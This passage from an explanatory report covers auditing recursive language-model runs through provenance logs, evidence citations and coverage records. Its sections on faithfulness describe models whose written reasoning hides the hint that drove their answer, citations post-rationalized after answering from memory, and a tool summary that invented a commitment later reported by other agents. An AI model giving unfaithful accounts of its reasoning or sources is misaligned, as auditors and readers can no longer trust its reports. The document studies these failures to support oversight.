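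*CatchBench* (2026) points out that tests like Who&When Pro begin with a run that has already failed. A real audit is also harder because the manager who doubts the figure of 112 doesn't know whether there is an error to find.

### Complete records with false reasons

A trace can mislead an auditor if it is incomplete or unfaithful. It is incomplete if it lacks something that affected the answer, such as the prompt a subcall received. For example, the Who&When benchmark stores what each agent produced but not the full context it received. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the newer benchmark TraceElephant stores that context for every step.

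A trace is unfaithful if the reasons a model wrote down aren't the ones that produced its output. Better logging can't fix this. Suppose a subcall receives the note about faulty B20 boilers together with a letter about a cold house. It answers "yes" and explains that a sudden loss of heat is typical of the B20 fault. The log contains the complete prompt, explanation and answer, but the explanation mentions only the letter, even though the note may have led the model to answer "yes".

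The auditor can test this by sending the letter again without the note. If the answer changes to "not stated", the original answer depended on the note, even if the model explained it differently. Researchers study the faithfulness of chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer, in a similar way. They add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Reasoning models often follow a hint without mentioning it.

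Written reasoning is still useful to an auditor. If a subcall's reasoning includes the assumption that every cold house has a B20, the auditor has good reason to check its answer. But an explanation that contains nothing suspicious doesn't rule out a mistake.

An RLM's code is more trustworthy in this respect because it is the program that ran, rather than a description of it. If the code adds up the "complaint" labels, that is how the run got its total. But the code doesn't show why a subcall returned a particular label, and on query 3 the final answer didn't come from the code.

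### What an auditor can replay

The strongest argument for recursion is that it divides the work into pieces an auditor can test separately. A plain subcall reads only its prompt. If the prompt for the 21st batch contains only letters 201 to 210 and the standard instructions, the auditor can tell without running anything that letter 12 didn't affect that batch's labels. In a single long chain of thought, any earlier sentence might have influenced any later one.

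The auditor can also resend the same prompt several times. If letter 207 is labeled "complaint" in half of the replies, it is probably a borderline case, and the original label was partly luck. Or the auditor can run ten letters with known labels through the same code to see whether it counts them correctly.

An auditor can sometimes remove or correct a subcall's result without running the model again. If the 21st subcall labelled four letters as complaints, removing it lowers the total from 112 to 108. If the auditor instead corrects two of those labels to "other", the total becomes 110. An auditor could also edit the middle of a chain of thought and let the model continue, but the model might then rewrite everything that follows, including parts that were right.

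However, removing one call at a time can hide which calls caused an error. If three subcalls vote on a letter and all three make the same mistake, removing any one of them leaves the result unchanged. None of the three looks responsible, so the auditor has to correct at least two together to change the result.

Removal also becomes expensive when the root's next step depends on the result. The root may write different code if the result changes, so the auditor has to rerun everything from that point. The model's choices also vary from run to run, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose correcting one call raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the auditor needs about 40 runs with the correction and 40 without it. If each run costs $1.12, like the one on query 3, testing one suspect call costs about $90. Liao and colleagues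 avoid this expense by asking a model to judge what a correction would have changed, but then the auditor has to trust that judgement.

### When recursion helps the auditor

Recursion makes auditing easier when each subcall has a small job with a checkable answer and code combines the answers. In GPT-5's run on query 74, for example, an auditor has to read only three subcalls and one article. Thirty subcalls from a single loop aren't much harder to audit, because reading the loop once shows how the code built all thirty prompts.

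Stored results also help in a long chain of dependent steps. If an error makes every later result wrong, the auditor can check the middle result, rule out the half that can't contain the first wrong result, and repeat. Finding the first wrong result among 1,000 takes about ten checks. This doesn't work if later steps hide the error, or if the auditor can't tell whether an intermediate result is right.

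Auditing is harder when the root changes its plan, reuses variable names for new attempts or writes the final answer itself. Extra depth makes it harder still. In the 10,505-call run, the root writes code on five turns, and its 100 children write code on another 500. The auditor can't assume that any two children divided their work the same way.

Auditing a run with another model still takes a lot of work. AgentScope took about 12 minutes and 242 model calls to examine a trace with 120 steps. At that rate, auditing the 10,505-call run would take about 21,000 calls, twice as many as the run itself, although many could run in parallel.

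## Provenance logs and evidence citations

An auditor can trace the figure of 112 complaints only if the run recorded how its steps were connected. A provenance log links each intermediate result to the call, input and source text that produced it. An evidence citation links a claim to the exact passage meant to support it, so a reader can check that claim without reading the whole run.

### One record per call

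Every subcall passes through `llm_query`, so that function is the natural place to write the log. The record for the 21st subcall in the letters run, which labelled letters 201 to 210, might look like this:

```
call:     21
parent:   root, turn 3
model:    gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, default settings
prompt:   instruction 4 + letters 201 to 210
sources:  letter 201, characters 0 to 1,764
          letter 202, characters 0 to 1,912
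          ... and eight more
used:     no earlier results
code:     root, turn 3, line 6
output:   other, complaint, other, ... (10 labels)
cost:     0.5 cents, 4.1 seconds
```

The log needs the exact model version because an auditor who resends the prompt to a newer version may get a different label. It also needs the exact prompt, since one added sentence, such as the note about B20 boilers, can change the answer. The root needs its own records, with the code and full output of each turn and a mark where the software shortened the output.

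The "parent" field records what launched a call, and the "used" field records which earlier results the call drew on. For example, calls 21 and 22 have the same parent, but call 22 uses nothing that call 21 returned. A call two turns later might have call 21's labels in its prompt, in which case its "used" field would list call 21.

Filling in "used" is the hard part. If the root's code pastes an earlier answer into a new prompt, `llm_query` receives a single piece of text and can't tell where each part came from. One solution is for the code to pass a list of pieces:

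```
llm_query([question, results[12], letters[207]])
```

The function joins the pieces into a prompt and logs the identifier of each one. The log still misses any answer that affects the run without appearing in a prompt, as when a "no" from one subcall makes the code skip the next ten letters. The root's decisions are even harder to trace, because anything in its history might have influenced them. The safe rule is to record each root turn as using everything in its history at that point, but late turns will then seem to depend on almost the whole run.

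### Tracing back and tracing forward

The records form a graph in which each result links to whatever produced it. A short function can follow the links:

```
def trace(item, links):
    found, todo = set(), [item]
    while todo:
        x = todo.pop()
        if x not in found:
            found.add(x)
            todo.extend(links[x])
    return found
```

If `links` lists what each item came from, the function traces a claim back to its sources. Starting from the figure of 112, it reaches the counting code, the 30 subcalls and the 300 letters. An auditor who doubts one letter can follow its branch and open one call instead of 30.

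If `links` lists where each item went, the same function can trace an error forward. For example, if the auditor finds a subcall that returned nine labels for ten letters, the forward trace lists every total, prompt and answer that depended on those labels and therefore has to be redone.

Forward tracing can also show when matching answers aren't independent. In the boiler example, the links run from the two letters that named the B20 to the root's note, and from the note to all 30 prompts. The 21 "yes" votes therefore share an origin, which the auditor couldn't tell from the votes alone. For query 3 of OOLONG-Pairs, a backward trace would have shown that the root wrote the final answer itself instead of taking it from a stored list.

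A trace gives every result that could have affected an answer, including many that made no difference.

### PROV, PROV-AGENT and OpenTelemetry

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, is a general vocabulary for such graphs. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) describes its three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is the person or software responsible. In the letters run, the letters, prompts and outputs are entities, and the subcalls and code runs are activities. The links have fixed names: an activity "used" an entity, and an entity "wasGeneratedBy" an activity.

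PROV has no classes for prompts or model calls, so Souza and colleagues added them, along with classes for responses and tools. Their software wraps the function that calls the model and records the prompt, the response and the model's name and settings.

One example is a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each printed layer, a physics model predicts what different settings would do, and an agent running GPT-4o chooses among the settings. Each choice feeds into the next, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. The provenance log lets a researcher retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, trace the choice back to the sensor readings, and list the later layers it affected.

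Souza and colleagues demonstrated these queries on a workflow that imitated the printing system, which was still under development. They didn't measure whether the log helped anyone find more errors or find them faster. Agent-BOM, a proposal that Hou and colleagues cite, also represents agents as a graph, but for security audits.

Many companies already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that records each operation as a span, with its start, its end and the span that started it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming each model call after the operation and the model. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends these rules to agents, with separate spans for invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. Both documents still have "Development" status, so the names may change.

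The conventions have moved closer to what an auditor needs. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, recent versions added an event for evaluation results and a span for retrieving documents. They also stopped logging every message as a separate event, because long conversations produced too many events to search easily.

A tree of spans shows which call started which, but not which earlier answer went into a prompt. An RLM log in this format would still need the "used" field and the source positions.

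Inconsistent identifiers complicate even the simpler job of grouping calls. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* describes this problem in its open-source system for building websites. The system put thread identifiers into tags with undocumented prefixes, so every log viewer needed its own way to identify which calls belonged together. One update introduced a new prefix that no existing viewer could read.

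### Three claims about one letter

Evidence citation adds a check to each claim as the run produces it:

1. The subcall returns each claim with the number of the letter and a passage copied from it word for word.
2. Ordinary code searches that letter for the passage. If the passage is there, the code records where it starts and ends. If it isn't, the code rejects the citation.
3. A separate model call reads the claim and the passage and decides whether the passage supports the claim.
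4. The code stores the claim with its pointer, and every parent passes the pointer up unchanged.

The code finds the position because language models are unreliable at counting characters:

```
def locate(number, passage):
    start = letters[number].find(passage)
    if passage == "" or start == -1:
        return None
    return number, start, start + len(passage)
```

Suppose letter 207 reads: "My boiler failed on 3 May. Your engineer came on 9 May. The house was cold for six days." A subcall returns three claims about it:

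| Claim | Passage returned | Position in letter 207 | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's house was cold for six days. | "The house was cold for six days." | 56 to 88 | Yes |
| The customer asked for a refund. | "Please refund the repair." | Not found | Not checked |
| The customer's B20 boiler failed. | "My boiler failed on 3 May." | 0 to 26 | No |

Code can check whether the quotation supporting a subcall's claim appears in the source. If the quotation is there, the code passes the claim and its source pointer to the parent; otherwise it rejects the claim without another model call. A missing quotation doesn't prove the claim false, since the subcall may have misquoted a real sentence rather than invented one, so the code can prompt once more for a passage or the answer "not found".

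The third claim passes the code's check because the quotation is real. The separate call has to detect that the letter doesn't specify the boiler model, so it should receive no background about the B20. If the parent removes "B20" from the claim, the same passage supports it.

An exact search can fail to find a genuine quotation if the model changed a curly apostrophe or a line break. The code can ignore such differences when it compares the texts, as long as it records the quotation's position in the original text.

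A real quotation can also mislead out of context. The customer who never received her refund wrote "my refund had gone through", but only to report what someone had told her. The separate call should therefore read the surrounding text too.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in two research agents. Extracts from web pages lost necessary context in 3.8% of cases in NVIDIA's AI-Q and 6.4% in ModelScope's MS-Agent. The paper's evaluation method also uses an exact search followed by a model's judgement, and gives the model up to five more attempts when a passage doesn't match.

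### Why a parent shouldn't cite a summary

If a parent agent cites its child's summary, a false statement in that summary can pass every later check. In one AI-Q run, a search tool summarised several pages about a new office of the United States Space Force and added a commitment to put tracking data into shared databases, which none of the pages mentioned. A research agent repeated the commitment with links to real articles, and the lead agent put it in the final report. Both agents accurately reported what they were given, so comparing each step with the previous one would have found no error after the search tool's summary. With a pointer to the original article, a check at any level could have shown that the commitment was made up.

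Agents in MS-Agent cite one another's notes by identifier. Some of these identifiers ended up in the final report, where they meant nothing to the reader.

Some claims depend on several passages. The figure of 112 needs pointers to 112 passages and a link to the code that counted them. If the root concludes that most complaints concern late engineers, it should attach the pointers for all the letters it relied on. It should also run a new support check on the conclusion, because each passage supports only a statement about its own letter.

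### How often citations hold up

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. The models searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software checked whether each link worked, and a judge model then decided whether the linked page was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with sources that supported 76.8% of its cited claims, and the open model OSS-120B did worst, at 24.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, although all its links worked and 93.7% of the pages were on topic. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the claim is right.

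The scoring may have been too strict, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the others could count as failures.

More searching made the citations less accurate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 10 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 78.6% to 45.9% to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 80.0% at 2 calls to 57.9% at 150. The samples were probably small, since Claude's scores at 50 calls, 98.0% for working links and 61.2% for support, equal 48 out of 49 and 30 out of 49. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a drop as large as GPT-5.4's.

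An RLM could avoid some of this decline, because each subcall can cite its passage while its context holds only a few pages. Onweller and colleagues tested limits on tool calls, not levels of recursion, so their results don't show whether an RLM would avoid it.

Hirsch and colleagues examined systems that divide research among several agents, which makes them more like an RLM. They ran three open-source systems on 20 questions and measured citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation whose cited sources support them. They then traced each failure back through the logs to the agent responsible:

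| System | Lead agent's model | Citation recall | Failures traced to the lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | GPT-5.2 | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | GPT-5 | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b | 7.1% | 100.0% |

The last column probably overstates the lead agent's share. The method starts from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds at fault, so a mistake by the lead agent can hide an earlier one by a helper. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, they found mistakes in 70.8% of sentences from its research agents and 30.9% of sentences from its lead agent.

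Results are much better in other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Part of the difference comes from what each test measures. If a report makes ten claims and gives good citations for five and none for the rest, all its citations are accurate but its recall is 50%.

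### Evidence that logs and citations help

Hirsch and colleagues used their findings to make two changes to AI-Q, and tested each one separately on 50 questions. In one version, the lead agent received extracts from the cited pages instead of the research agents' notes. In the other, its instructions told it not to use information without a citation. Citation precision in this table is the share of citations that support their claims, and the ranges are standard errors:

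| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction on citations | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The first change directly tests giving a parent the source text instead of a child's summary. Its gain of about five points in recall is promising but uncertain, because the difference would have a standard error of nearly six points if the two averages were independent. All versions answered the same questions, so a paired comparison might give a clearer result. Report quality didn't improve, so the experiment shows at most that the citations got better.

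The best evidence that structured records help find errors comes from AgentScope's graphs. Bi and colleagues report that on AgentErrata, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 as the judge correctly identified the type of failure in 45.87% of runs, compared with 18.15% for a single prompt that listed the possible failures. AgentScope probably has an advantage on that benchmark, which also affects this comparison.

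None of these experiments tested a recursive agent. AI-Q's lead agent delegates to helpers whose roles the developers fixed in advance, whereas an RLM determines how to divide the work as it runs.

### When the cited source isn't the real source

A cited passage can support a claim that the model got from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to make it.

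Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It answers "Berlin", then searches the documents and cites one that supports this answer. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without that document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for post-rationalized citations. A model answered a question from five passages and cited one of them. The researchers then copied four words of its answer to the end of a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited a passage about the plot of a Batman cartoon, which was unrelated to Ledger apart from the added words.

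Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, switched its citation to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The comparison rate was zero because the prompt without the planted words was identical to the original. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search and answer correctly did no better. Their training rewarded correct answers but not citing the right passage.

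Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage may instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain words from the answer. They didn't check a sample by hand to see how often this applied. Wallat and colleagues had reported a rate of up to 57%, but they used a much larger model and counted only answers that repeated the planted words.

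An RLM's log can rule out some false sources, because a plain subcall can't have used a document that wasn't in its prompt, but it can't rule out the model's memory as the source of an answer. GPT-5 apparently identified the stew in query 74 before it had read any document about it, and a model that can do this might also produce an answer from memory and then search for a page to cite.

An auditor can remove the cited passage and send the prompt again, as with the note about B20 boilers, rather than trust the model's written reasons. If the answer disappears, the model probably relied on the passage. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used its memory or another passage with the same information.

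### A record of what the agent didn't read

Even a perfect citation covers only the text that the agent found. In the refund example, the root could have quoted the staff tool accurately and still missed the real cause in `events/dispatch.py`. A coverage record lists what the run examined and how closely:

| File | Searched for `handle_refund` | Matches | Read by a subcall |
|---|---|---|---|
| `billing/refunds.py` | Yes | 1 | No |
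| `admin/tools.py` | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| `events/dispatch.py` | Yes | 0 | No |

This table shows that one keyword search was the only reason for ignoring the third file. The record should include the exact search terms and any limit on matches.

The log already contains most of this information. Code can combine the source positions from all the prompts and list the gaps without more model calls. Hirsch and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They used the logs to list every page an agent had retrieved, then discarded citations to any other page.

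Coverage matters especially for negative findings. A subcall that labels a letter "complaint" can quote the sentence that justifies the label, but it has nothing to quote for the 188 letters labeled "other", because that label means the letter contains no such sentence. The record can show that a subcall received each of these letters in full, but the subcall may still have overlooked a complaint, so someone has to reread a sample.

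### Judges, storage and private data

The model that checks support makes mistakes too. Hirsch and colleagues compared their automated method with human decisions on 50 sentences, and the two matched on 76%. People sometimes disagreed with each other, and the task had six possible labels, so a simple yes-or-no check may be more reliable. If the same model writes and checks a claim, it may also repeat its misunderstanding when checking.

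Full logs repeat a lot of text. In the earlier example of a 40-turn run, only 80,000 of the 1.64 million input tokens are distinct. The log should therefore store each piece of text once and record each prompt as a list of references to those pieces.

The letters may contain addresses, bank details or medical information, and a full log duplicates them. If a customer asks for a letter to be deleted, the company has to delete its text from the log as well. Storing only pointers avoids the duplication, but then nobody can check a citation after the letter is deleted. A hash, a short code calculated from a text, can at least show whether the letter has changed since the run.

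Logs should include saved copies of web pages, because pages change and disappear. Hirsch and colleagues therefore checked citations against the pages in their logs, which also avoided problems with paywalls.

Someone still has to read the log, but a random sample makes this manageable. If an auditor checks 20 of the 112 quotations at random and all of them support their labels, the share of all 112 that don't is probably below 14%. This check doesn't measure how many complaints are among the other 188 letters, which need their own sample.

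### What each measure costs

The original letters run used 30 subcalls. These are the extra calls that each measure would need, not counting retries:

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Extra calls for 300 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Links between results | Runs that are hard to audit; guesses that look confirmed | 0 |
| Exact search for each quotation | False statements with invented evidence | 0 |
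| Separate support check | False statements with irrelevant evidence | 112, or 12 in batches of ten |
| Coverage record | Missed evidence | 0 |
| Rereading a sample of 44 "other" letters | Missed evidence; wrong labels | 44, or 5 in batches |
| Removing the cited passage, for 20 claims | Citations that hide the real source | 20 |
| Cost of each call | Runaway cost | 0 |

The last measure only shows where the money went, so the run still needs a budget that can stop it.

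The support check would raise the number of subcalls from 30 to 142 but add only about 45% to their input tokens. A letter averages 450 tokens, so 112 separate checks, each reading a whole letter and 100 tokens of instructions, would read about 62,000 tokens, compared with 138,000 for the original subcalls. Batches of ten would reduce the extra input to about 52,000 tokens, but they would put several customers' letters in the same prompt, where the judge can confuse one with another.
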